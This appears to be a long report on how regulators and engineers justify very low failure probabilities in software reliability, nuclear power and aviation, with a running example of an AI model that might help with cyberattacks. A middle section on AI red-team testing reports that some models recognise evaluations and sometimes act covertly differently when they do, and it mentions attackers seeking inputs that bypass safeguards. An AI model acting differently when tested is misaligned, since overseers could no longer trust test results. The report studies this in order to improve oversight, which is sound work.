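Engineers had hoped to save time with reliability-growth models. Testers run a program until it fails, fix the fault and start again, and the model extrapolates the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program that failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on fewer than 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target once testers had removed 23 faults, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. For five other programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Finding the last fault would take between 19 and 66 years even for a system that receives only one input a minute, with tests running 1,000 times faster than normal use and a target of one failure in a billion hours.

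Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, explains that testers tend to first find the faults that cause frequent failures, so each remaining fault takes longer to find and removing it improves reliability less. In one military-style command system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In a set of large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each have caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of use.

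Littlewood's more basic objection is that the latest repair to safety-critical software may have introduced a new fault. The cautious course is to treat a repaired program as new and count only the failure-free time since the repair. Aviation's software standard avoids the problem by setting no numerical target for software errors.

### Separately written programs

Another way to reach a very low failure rate is to have several teams write the same program and let the versions vote. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours, although nobody had tested any version beyond a few million runs. If the failures are not independent, the system's chance of failing in an hour could be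 anywhere from zero to about 1%.

Showing that the versions fail independently takes as long as testing the whole system. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run the system for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would calculate a system failure rate about 300 times too low.

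The best-known experiment on this question found that programmers' mistakes are not independent. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), had 27 students at two universities each write a version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They ran every version on the same million test cases. Six versions never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together in about 130 cases, but this happened in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight versions failed.

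Some programmers made the same mistake when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They forgot one of the two ways this can happen. Students at different universities shared such errors, so a common teacher doesn't explain them. Littlewood adds that versions can fail together even if the teams work independently, because some inputs are harder than others for everyone.

Knight and Leveson tested only one problem, with programs of no more than about 1,000 lines, and cautioned that the result might not apply elsewhere. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, though Butler and Finelli report that other researchers confirmed its main finding. Separate versions make a system more reliable, but nobody can say how much without measuring how often they fail together. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with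 the idea again because language models have made extra versions cheap. Versions written by the same model could well share mistakes too.

### How far a clean record reaches

Littlewood and his colleague Lorenzo Strigini calculated in 1993 that if a system has run for a certain time without failing, and there is no other evidence, it has only about a 50% chance of running that long again without failing.

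The result comes from treating every possible failure rate as equally plausible before the test. After t hours without a failure, high rates become less plausible, and the chance of surviving another s hours is t/(t + s). When s equals t, this is one half. To be 99% sure of surviving the next 100 hours, an engineer would need 9,900 hours without a failure. An engineer with good reason to expect a low failure rate could claim a higher chance of survival, but that claim would rest partly on evidence other than the test.

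### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Engineers can also reach a tiny probability by calculation, as with the event tree for a nuclear plant. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the probability of catastrophe only if the calculation is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the analysis is sound, the probability that matters is

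P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion (10⁻⁹). Suppose also that there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one-in-10,000 chance of the catastrophe if it does. The case where the report is sound adds about 10⁻⁹ to the overall probability, and the case where it is flawed adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁷. The total is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure. If the analysts refined their calculation and got one in a trillion, the total would hardly change, because almost all of it comes from the chance of a flaw.

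The chance that the report is wrong may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also describe a safety analysis that put the yearly chance of a particle collider in New York destroying the Earth below two in a billion. If each of the roughly 30 steps in its argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

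That analysis did contain a flaw. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. The flaw did no harm, because their corrected figure was lower than the original, but nobody knew that when the collider started.

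The chance of catastrophe if the analysis is wrong is the hardest number to estimate, because the analysts' reasoning is then no longer a guide. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what it should be for a particle collider. The formula is therefore better for spotting an overconfident claim than for producing a replacement estimate. It also shows why a second, independent argument for safety strengthens a claim, since both arguments would have to be wrong for the claim to lose its support. A later report on black holes at CERN's Large Hadron Collider gave three arguments, each meant to hold if the ones before it failed.

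### The running example

The model never gave enough help for a major cyberattack in 10,000 tests, so the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the probability that it would do so in any one attempt. With a million attempts a year, the developer can't rule out 300 successes a year. At that rate, if one success in 1,000 led to a billion-dollar attack, such an attack would happen about every three years.

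The true number of successes may be zero, but the tests can't show that. On Littlewood and Strigini's assumptions, the chance that a million real attempts would all fail is about 1%. To bring the upper bound down to one success a year, the testers would need three million attempts with no successes.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean test result should change someone's view of a model's safety. If one model gives dangerous help once in 1,000 attempts and another does so half as often, the safer model is about 150 times as likely to get through 10,000 tests without giving any. If the rates are one in 100,000 and one in 200,000, the safer model is only about 5% more likely to do so. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, concludes that current test suites are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare,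 catastrophic ones.

Skilled testers can do better than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur imagines a testing campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If an unsafe model causes harm once in 1,000 ordinary prompts and a safe one half as often, one failed campaign would be as informative as about 4,400 ordinary prompts that produced no harm. But the developer would need to know the campaign's two success rates, and could learn them only by trying it on models already known to be safe or unsafe.

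### Where the assumptions fail for AI

Ladkin and Littlewood stress that the 3/n bound holds only under strict conditions. The inputs in use must follow exactly the same distribution as those in the test. The trials must be independent, the probability of failure must stay constant, and the testers must notice every failure.

They illustrate the condition on inputs with software that has a hidden maintenance mode, triggered by a particular combination of inputs. That combination never occurs in the supplier's records, so they show no failures. A customer whose equipment happens to send it will see the software fail repeatedly. An attacker who wants a model to ignore its safeguards will deliberately search for an input like this, and the 10,000 tests may not have included one.

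Real attempts are not independent either. People share prompts that work, so the number of successes could far exceed 300. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that tests also support weaker claims when an AI agent keeps its partial progress after a failure. In the paper's example, an agent has to complete four steps in order, and testers see it fail ten times at each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the tests show with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 tries at individual steps. If it keeps the steps it has completed, as a hacker keeps a stolen password when the next step fails, the same tests support that claim for only 10 tries.

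Published test results often don't count independent trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares results from three developers. OpenAI reported repeated runs of one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each, and Google allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the task. None of these counts can directly replace n in the formula. A reported success rate of 0% can't be used without the number of trials.

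The probability of failure doesn't stay constant either, because developers keep changing their models and safeguards. If a changed model counts as a new one, as Littlewood advises for repaired programs, each update resets n to zero. A developer that fixes every weakness as soon as someone finds it may never build up a long record for any one version.

Some models can also detect when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after each session whether it had been a test. Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without prompting in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11% for Opus 4.5, so a tester who read only the unprompted remarks would have thought the newer model less aware. *Evaluation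 Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and found that the internal activity of all six distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance.

Models sometimes, but not always, act differently when they recognise a test. In one experiment, adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. If a model refuses dangerous requests more reliably when it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind will only give a more precise estimate of how often it refuses during tests, not in real use.

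Testers can also miss failures, because judging whether an answer gives enough help for a major cyberattack takes expertise. If they missed half of the failures, the bound in the running example would double to 600 a year.

### What other evidence can add

Direct testing can establish very small failure probabilities for some small programs. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, cites a requirement of 4.61 million tests without a failure to show a failure rate below one in a million with 99% confidence. His equipment ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, so a single core could finish in about four hours. For some simple programs, he could test every possible input. An AI developer might also be able to automate millions of tests, but it would need an automatic and very reliable way to judge each answer.

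Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and conservative Bayesian methods let them use this knowledge without overstating it. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates the worst result consistent with them. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive such worst-case figures for the chance that software will keep working without failure.

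In the running example, suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the model can't give enough help at all, and has no view about how often it would do so otherwise. If the model passes all 10,000 tests, the chance that the next 10,000 attempts will all fail is at least 97%, compared with 50% when the assessor knew nothing beforehand. But for the next million attempts, the guaranteed minimum is 90.5%, barely above the 90% the assessor started with. The worst case is a model that gives enough help about once in 200,000 attempts, because it would probably pass all 10,000 tests but would almost certainly give enough help at least once in a million attempts. Nearly all the assurance about the first year therefore comes from the initial belief, and a regulator would have to examine the reasons for it.

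Those reasons matter even more if the tests may be correlated. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) found that an assessor who begins with too little confidence will eventually lose confidence as good results accumulate, because a long run of them may mean only that the tests were too much alike.

A developer can also gather evidence during a gradual release. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes this approach for self-driving cars. The company starts with a small amount of driving that its existing evidence supports, and each period without failure justifies a longer one. The paper also describes ways to carry evidence from one version to the next if there is reason to believe the change was an improvement. An AI developer could do the same with a limited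 number of users if it could detect each case in which the model gave dangerous help, but it couldn't do so with a model that anyone can download.

Finally, an engineer can make modest claims about several layers of protection instead of an extreme claim about one. Littlewood considers a complex main safety system that fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed, with a much simpler backup. If there is only a 1% chance that the backup has any fault, both will fail at most about once in a million times. This assumes that the main system's failures are unrelated to whether the backup has a fault, which Littlewood finds more plausible than assuming that two complex programs fail independently. But few AI safeguards are simple enough for anyone to be 99% sure they have no faults, so an AI developer would usually have to measure how often each layer fails.

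The developer in the running example could add a team that watches for attackers and closes their accounts. If the team caught every attacker in 300 exercises, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence that the team misses no more than one in 100. Multiplying this bound by the one on the model would reduce the number of successful attacks that the developer can't rule out from 300 a year to three. The multiplication is valid only if people who get past the model's refusals are no better than others at hiding from the team, but skilled attackers may well be better at both. The developer should therefore run the exercises with testers who have already got past the refusals, or who use a version of the model without them. Running 300 such exercises is far more practical than making three million attempts on the model, although the result still depends on the testers being as skilled as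 real attackers.

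## Nuclear power: qualitative goals with numerical objectives beneath them

American regulators license nuclear reactors whose accident rates no test could establish. Since 1986 they have described the level of safety they want in words and used numbers to help judge whether plants reach it. The numbers cover only accidents. Regulators thought nobody could measure the risk of sabotage, so they instead describe the attackers a plant must be able to defeat.

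### Licensing before anyone could calculate the risk

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of public health and safety. Congress left the meaning of that phrase to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), still applies the standard.

According to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, early regulators knew too little about reactor accidents to estimate their probability. Instead, they chose a set of severe hypothetical accidents, made conservative assumptions about each, and asked whether people outside the plant would still be safe. They relied on defence in depth to cover whatever they had overlooked.

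This approach needs no probabilities, but someone has to decide which accidents belong in the set. An engineer who plans for a broken pipe and not for a meteorite has judged the meteorite too unlikely to matter. The regulators also never said how much risk remained once a plant had passed. In 1967 F. R. Farmer of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority suggested that they do so by setting an acceptable frequency for each size of radioactive release. In 1973 the American regulator's staff proposed a target of less than one serious accident in a million reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). Nobody yet had a way to tell whether a reactor met such a target.

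### The Reactor Safety Study and the Lewis review

In 1975 the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study, in which a team led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen used event trees to trace how accidents could develop in two American plants. The team estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. It also found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, which had taken up most of the regulators' attention.

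The executive summary caused the most trouble. In it, the team estimated that 100 reactors together had about a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing 1,000 people or more, roughly the same as meteorites.

A group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the NRC and reported in 1978. It could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but it concluded that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated their uncertainty. The reviewers liked the method and wanted the NRC to use it more, but they thought the summary described the study badly and was easy to misuse. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable.

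Ten weeks later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Rasmussen's team had ranked this kind of accident, a small leak made worse by human error, as important. Although the NRC had good reason to distrust the study's total, it could have made more use of the ranking.

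### The case for yardsticks

In May 1979, seven weeks after the accident, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended numerical safety goals. The committee, outside experts who advise the NRC, accepted that estimates of risk were very uncertain and that engineering judgment would often be the main or only basis for a decision. It thought numbers could still serve as "yardsticks" for that judgment. A stated goal would at least let regulators judge different plants by the same standard.

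The committee's trial proposal of 1980 was stricter than what followed. For each kind of risk it set a limit, above which a plant would be unacceptable, and a lower number as a goal. Pollution from coal plants was thought to kill between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, so the committee proposed a limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths from the same amount of nuclear electricity, and a goal of fewer than two. It also gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2. A single accident with 1,000 early deaths would count as about 4,000 deaths.

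The five commissioners who run the NRC kept the idea of numerical goals but dropped the upper limits. They tried out a draft policy for two years from 1983, without using it to license plants. The staff found the draft generally consistent with some earlier decisions, but according to the NRC history, this result depended on how they applied the goals and treated uncertainty. The trial left so much room for interpretation that it could hardly have shown the goals were wrong.

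### The 1986 policy

The final policy has two qualitative goals. Individuals should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from nuclear power plants. The risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks.

Two numerical health objectives help the NRC judge whether plants meet these goals. Each is 0.1% of a risk that people already face:

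| | Yearly risk from other causes | Health objective (0.1% of that risk) | People covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt death in an accident | About 5 in 10,000 | 5 in 10 million | The average person within a mile of the plant |
| Death from cancer | About 2 in 1,000 | 2 in a million | The population within 10 miles |

The commissioners thought that at 0.1%, people living near a plant would have no special reason for concern. They added that a plant above 0.1% would not necessarily pose a significant risk. Because the objectives are percentages of existing death rates, they would loosen if more people died of cancer or in car crashes.

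The distances matter because each objective applies to an average risk. The 1983 draft averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles, an area 25 times as large, where the low risk to many people would have diluted the higher risk to those nearby.

Neither objective depends on how many people live near the plant, as the advisory committee pointed out about the cancer objective in 1985. If each neighbour's risk of cancer death were exactly 2 in a million per year, a plant with 1,000 neighbours would cause one cancer death in 500 years, and a plant with a million neighbours would cause two a year. Both would meet the objective. The qualitative goal about society therefore has no numerical objective that reflects total harm.

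The NRC compares mean estimates with its objectives. Suppose analysts think a reactor's core melts either once in 10,000 years or once in a million years, and consider the two equally likely. The mean frequency is about once in 20,000 years, and almost all of that comes from the pessimistic possibility. A developer therefore can't make a reactor look much safer by adding a very optimistic possibility to a pessimistic one, although the developer can still leave the pessimistic one out. The commissioners also asked the staff to report the uncertainty around the mean and to support the estimate with defence in depth.

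They explained that in setting the numbers they were discussing "acceptable risks, not acceptable deaths". *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001) repeated this explanation in a draft revision of the policy.

### From deaths to damaged cores

To estimate deaths, an analyst has to model the reactor, the weather, the evacuation and the effects of radiation on health. The NRC therefore uses simpler measures that concern only the plant. In 1986 the commissioners suggested a guideline of less than one large release of radioactive material per million reactor-years, but the staff could not find a practical definition of "large". Every definition they tried made the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and they gave up in 1993.

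The staff settled on two other benchmarks. Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. A large early release, meaning one that reaches people nearby before they can evacuate, should happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years.

These benchmarks can be compared with the health objectives by multiplying the frequency of an accident by the chance that it kills a given person. If a large early release happens once in 100,000 years and has a 5% chance of killing the average person within a mile, that person's yearly risk is 5 in 10 million, which equals the objective. A plant with core damage once in 10,000 years meets the cancer objective if each such accident gives the average person within 10 miles at most a 2% chance of dying of cancer as a result.

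In the hypothetical plant from the start of this report, the cooling fails after a pipe break about once in 100,000 years, and the containment then fails one time in ten, so the plant meets both benchmarks by a factor of ten. Including the earthquakes that also knock out the cooling raises the frequency of core damage to about once in 9,200 years and that of a release to about once in 92,000 years, so the plant misses both benchmarks.

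With separate benchmarks for core damage and release, a plant can't rely entirely on one layer of protection. A reactor whose core melted on average once in 1,000 years, inside a containment that held 99 times in 100, would just meet the release benchmark, but its core-damage rate would be ten times too high.

### Why the goals are not limits

A plant may operate even if its estimated risk exceeds a goal. The legal test is still adequate protection, which the NRC presumes a plant provides if it complies with the regulations. The NRC can require more than compliance if somebody discovers a new hazard.

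The advisory committee wanted the goals to affect the legal test indirectly. It proposed that the NRC judge its regulations by whether the plants licensed under them, as a group, met the goals. The commissioners largely agreed in 1990. A sample of risk assessments suggested that plants were already safer than the health objectives required, but the commissioners thought the estimates too uncertain to use the objectives as licensing requirements. They also declined to define adequate protection in general and said they would decide it case by case.

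Travers's draft would have stated in the policy that the goals "are not limits, but goals". The commissioners never adopted the draft, for reasons unrelated to this statement, but they do treat the goals this way in practice.

The numerical objectives still affect regulatory decisions. To require a safety improvement that goes beyond adequate protection at an existing plant, the NRC usually has to show that it would substantially increase safety and justify its cost. Its staff treat a reduction of at least one in 10,000 in the yearly chance of core damage as clearly substantial. When an operator wants to change an approved plant whose estimated chance of core damage is above one in 10,000 per year, the staff expect the change to lower that chance or leave it the same.

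An estimate can therefore influence many decisions without determining whether a plant may run. This keeps a bad estimate from closing a safe plant, but it could also let a plant miss the goals for years without breaking a rule.

### What the numbers leave out

The health objectives cover deaths but not contaminated land or lost homes. Nobody died of acute radiation sickness in the Fukushima accident of 2011, but more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. In 2000, NRC staff had considered a goal for land contamination and rejected it because they could not predict such damage well enough. After Fukushima, most of the advisory committee wanted to explore broader changes, but in 2013 the commissioners chose instead to update the guidance on costs and benefits.

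The quality of a plant's management is also unquantified. The advisory committee proposed an objective for it in 1987 but could not say how to measure it. The commissioners agreed that good operation was vital to safety and told the staff to treat the quality of operation as a major source of uncertainty.

The policy also excludes sabotage. The NRC history explains that the 1983 statement left it out because "there is no basis for measuring risk in these cases". The commissioners said they would do everything necessary to keep the risk very low, which is a qualitative target with no numerical objective beneath it.

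### The design-basis threat

For sabotage, the NRC uses a design-basis threat, a description of the attackers that a plant's owner must be prepared to defeat. The public version includes well-trained attackers who are willing to die, carry automatic weapons and explosives, and may have help from an employee. It also covers vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The NRC keeps some details secret, such as the number of attackers. Federal law requires mock attacks at each plant at least once every three years, so inspectors can see whether its guards would defeat such attackers.

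Nobody has to estimate how often such attackers will come, because the owner assumes that they will. Britain's HSE similarly assumes a credible bad scenario when it can't assess a risk. But the NRC still has to judge likelihood when it decides whether to plan for five attackers or fifty. It added vehicle bombs to its description of the attackers in 1994, a year after a man drove through the gates of Three Mile Island and terrorists bombed the World Trade Center. It strengthened the description again after the attacks of September 2001.

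The cost of defence can also influence the choice. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found that NRC staff had removed some weapons from a draft after the industry objected. It said this made it look as if the staff had considered what the industry could afford to defend against, as well as what terrorists might do. Outsiders can't easily check, because the details are secret. Plant owners also don't have to defend against enemy states, since the NRC leaves that to the government.

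### Mothers for Peace

In 2006 a federal appeals court considered whether the NRC could leave terrorism out of an environmental review because it could not quantify the risk. The San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local group in California, had challenged a plan to store used fuel at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Federal law requires agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions, and the group wanted the NRC to include the effects of a terrorist attack.

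The NRC refused. It argued that an attack was too remote a consequence of licensing the site, and that an analysis would be meaningless because nobody could determine the attack's probability. It also did not want to discuss security in public.

The court rejected these arguments. It noted that the NRC was putting great effort into defending plants against terrorists, so the agency evidently thought the risk was significant. If the risk was significant enough to need defences, the NRC had to consider its effects, with or without a precise figure. The NRC's own rules already required its staff to discuss important factors in words when they could not quantify them.

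The ruling required an analysis but set no level of safety. The NRC's staff then examined plausible attacks on the fuel store, without giving the probability of an attack, and concluded that the environmental effects would not be significant. The same court accepted that analysis in 2011. In a 2009 case about a New Jersey plant, another federal appeals court had disagreed with the 2006 ruling because it thought the link between a licence and a terrorist attack was too indirect. The NRC has therefore applied the 2006 ruling only in the western states covered by the court that issued it.

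### British targets and limits on claims for software

Britain's ONR gives its inspectors pairs of numbers, as the American advisory committee had proposed in 1980. The 2014 edition of its safety assessment principles, which it began to revise in 2026, includes these:

| Yearly risk from accidents at a site | Upper level | Level to aim at |
|---|---|---|
| Death of an individual outside the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
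| An accident that kills 100 people or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

ONR expects a new plant to be at least below the upper level. Once a plant reaches the lower level, inspectors need not press for more improvements, but the operator still has a legal duty to reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable. An operator that could cheaply make its plant safer therefore cannot use meeting a number as a defence. The second row also covers the total harm from a single accident, which the American health objectives do not cover.

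British regulators also limit how much reliability an operator may claim for a safety system. For a simple system, ONR's guidance puts the best reasonable claim at about one failure in 100,000 demands, because similar parts may all fail for the same reason. Operators may claim less for complex or novel systems. Britain and several other European countries agreed to treat with extreme caution any claim that a single software-based system would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, since testers can't run enough realistic trials to support a much lower figure.

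Suppose a plant needs to shut down safely in all but one of every 10 million emergencies. If its software is credited with failing only once in 10,000 emergencies, the designer has to add a different system that fails no more than once in 1,000, and show that the two are unlikely to fail together. More testing of the software won't remove the need for the second system.

This affected the design of the reactors at Hinkley Point C in south-west England. British regulators objected that the original design relied too heavily on computers. The designers reduced their claims for the computer systems and added a backup that does not use computers.

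An operator can't rely on the cap alone to justify its software. ONR also asks for evidence that the programmers followed good methods, and for independent checks of the finished product. The cap is an expert judgment, not a measured failure rate, but it prevents an operator from meeting the safety target by claiming an implausibly low failure rate.

### Part 53 and the meaning of "safe enough"

The US rules for licensing reactors assumed large plants cooled by ordinary water. In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published optional rules for other designs, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), usually called Part 53. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes Part 53 as less prescriptive than the older rules.

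Part 53 keeps some fixed requirements. For a set of severe hypothetical accidents, the developer must show that someone at the edge of the site would receive no more than 25 rem of radiation in two hours. The NRC stresses that it uses this figure to test designs and does not regard it as an acceptable dose. For other accidents, the developer may not rely on only one engineered feature or human action.

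The developer must also assess the plant's overall risk, using a measure and a target that the NRC accepts. An earlier draft of the rule contained the 1986 health objectives, but the commissioners had them removed in 2024. In its response to public comments, the NRC (2026) calls the objectives "one acceptable approach" and says applicants may propose others.

Some commenters wanted a fixed number. One asked the NRC to put the health objectives in the rule so that human health would come before efficiency. Another pointed out that the NRC had needed years to agree on its measures, and thought it unrealistic to expect a company to invent one and get it approved within a single application. This commenter predicted that most companies would fall back on the 1986 objectives, and that the rest might face different standards for similar plants.

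*Part 53*, an analysis by the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear think tank, welcomes the rule but makes a similar criticism. It argues that "safe enough" still has no clear definition and that the health objectives will become an implicit standard without the clarity of an explicit one.

The NRC answered that no single requirement determines whether a plant is "safe enough", and that adequate protection comes from all of its requirements together. It also denied that the 1986 objectives would become compulsory in practice. This is consistent with what the commissioners said in 1990, but plant safety then depended mostly on detailed design rules. Part 53 has fewer of these rules, so safety depends more on the measure each applicant chooses.

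Other commenters wanted less emphasis on numbers. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) had argued that a measure of overall risk could complete a flexible framework for new reactors. In its comments on the rule, the Alliance suggested calling the measure one of "safety", so that companies would know they could also use qualitative evaluations. The NRC kept the word "risk" but changed the final rule to allow other systematic methods besides probabilistic risk assessment, which helps developers of new designs with little operating history.

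Two commenters argued that an accurate estimate matters less than confidence that the risk is below an acceptable level. The NRC agreed with the principle and said a simple method that gives an upper bound may be enough if the developer can justify it. For example, a small reactor might contain so little radioactive material that even a complete release would barely affect anyone outside the site. Its developer could show this without knowing how often accidents would happen.

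In August 2026 the NRC asked for comments on a draft guide, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), which describes measures its staff would accept. If most applicants follow the final guide, it may become the common standard that the rule lacks.

The NRC is also revising its other regulations under a 2025 presidential order. One proposal would classify sites by the dose that people could receive if nothing reduced the release, according to a 2026 letter on the NRC website. This measures severity without requiring an accident probability. Another proposal would end the duty to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", leaving only the numerical legal maximum. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, explains that operators now have to keep reducing doses that are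 already below that maximum.

### Predictions and the accident record

The world's nuclear power plants had operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years by the mid-2020s. In that time, three major accidents melted cores in five reactors, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. Several smaller or experimental reactors also suffered partial meltdowns, mostly in the early decades, and including them would raise the count.

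The table shows how surprising this record would be if every reactor had the same constant risk and accidents were independent:

| Assumed rate of core melts | Expected number in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of 3 or more | Chance of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (NRC benchmark) | 2 | 32% | 5% |
| 1 in 20,000 (Reactor Safety Study) | 1 | 8% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 (a goal for newer designs) | 0.2 | 0.1% | 0.0002% |

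The record fits the NRC benchmark well if Fukushima counts as one accident, but poorly if it counts as three. Counting it as one suits the calculation better, because a single tsunami disabled all three reactors and the melts were not independent. But measuring how often reactors melt requires counting all three. An assessment that considers each reactor separately will also miss accidents that spread across a site.

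The comparison is also unfair to the Reactor Safety Study in one respect, because the study covered American reactors and Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design. American plants have had one major core melt in about 5,000 reactor-years. The 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about one in 900 reactor-years to one in 200,000. The record therefore can't show whether American plants meet the benchmark of one in 10,000, let alone the stricter benchmark for large early releases.

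Even without Three Mile Island, there would be too little evidence to confirm the benchmark. American plants have run for about 4,500 reactor-years since 1979 with no core melt, which rules out a rate above about one in 1,500. Confirming the benchmark would take 30,000 reactor-years without a melt, or more than 300 years at the present number of reactors. The plants have also changed since 1979, partly because of Three Mile Island, so older experience may understate their safety. These are good reasons to use the benchmark as a goal rather than a limit. A regulator that enforced it as a limit would be closing or licensing plants based on calculations that can't yet be checked against the accident record.

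### Goals and a design-basis threat for the AI model

A regulator could set a similar goal for the developer in the running example, that the model should add no significant risk of a major cyberattack. The regulator might borrow the 0.1% figure as its numerical objective, but it would have to decide what to take 0.1% of. Cybercrime costs the world perhaps $500 billion a year, the estimate that Anterola and colleagues used. Taking 0.1% of that would let the model add $500 million a year in expected damage, or one billion-dollar attack every two years. If the regulator instead took 0.1% of the number of billion-dollar attacks, and other causes produced one a year, the model could add only one every 1,000 years, a limit 500 times stricter.

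If the regulator chooses the stricter target, it could also set a benchmark closer to what the developer can test, as the NRC did with core damage. If one case of sufficient help in 1,000 leads to a billion-dollar attack, the benchmark would allow the model to give that help about once a year. The developer's 10,000 failed attempts can't rule out that the model would give it 300 times a year. A limit would therefore bar the release, while a goal would let the regulator allow it and treat the gap as a reason to add safeguards. However, the NRC used models of how radiation spreads and harms people to link its benchmarks to deaths, and the one-in-1,000 figure here is invented.

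A more basic problem with this approach is that the NRC left sabotage out of its numerical goals. A cyberattack is deliberate, so it resembles sabotage more than a burst pipe.

A regulator that used a design-basis threat would not need most of these figures. It might describe four experienced hackers with six months, $1 million, hundreds of accounts, every published method of bypassing the model's safeguards, and an accomplice on the developer's staff. Testers would play these attackers. The developer would pass if the model withheld the help they needed, or if staff noticed them and cut off their access in time.

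The comparison with a nuclear plant is weaker once the model is in use. Few people try to storm a power station, and those who fail can rarely try again. People may attack the model a million times a year and share what they learn, so a successful defence in one exercise is weaker evidence that the defences will hold the following year. The developer would have to repeat the exercises often, and the regulator would have to update the description as new methods appeared. If anyone could download the model, the only remaining protections would be its own refusals and the defences of possible victims.

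The regulator would also have to decide who deals with attackers beyond the description, such as a foreign intelligence service. In nuclear power, the government is responsible for them. A developer could not stop such an attacker alone. But the regulator could follow the reasoning in the Mothers for Peace case and require the developer to describe what the attacker might do with the model, how much damage could follow, and what might contain the damage, even if nobody could say how likely the attack was.

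## Aviation: a one-in-a-billion target that leaves out software faults

Regulators of large passenger aircraft require any failure that would normally destroy the aircraft to be "extremely improbable", which they take to mean about once in a billion flight hours. The figure covers parts that break but not software errors, pilot mistakes or sabotage, which regulators handle with qualitative rules.

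### The worse the effect, the rarer it must be

The American rule is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a closely matching rule with the same number. Both deal with "failure conditions", meaning what happens to the aircraft and the people aboard, whatever combination of faults caused it. A manufacturer lists the aircraft's functions, asks what would happen if each one stopped or went wrong, and rates the result. In guidance on how to comply, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration pairs each rating with a maximum frequency:

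| Severity | Typical effect | Requirement in words | Highest rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
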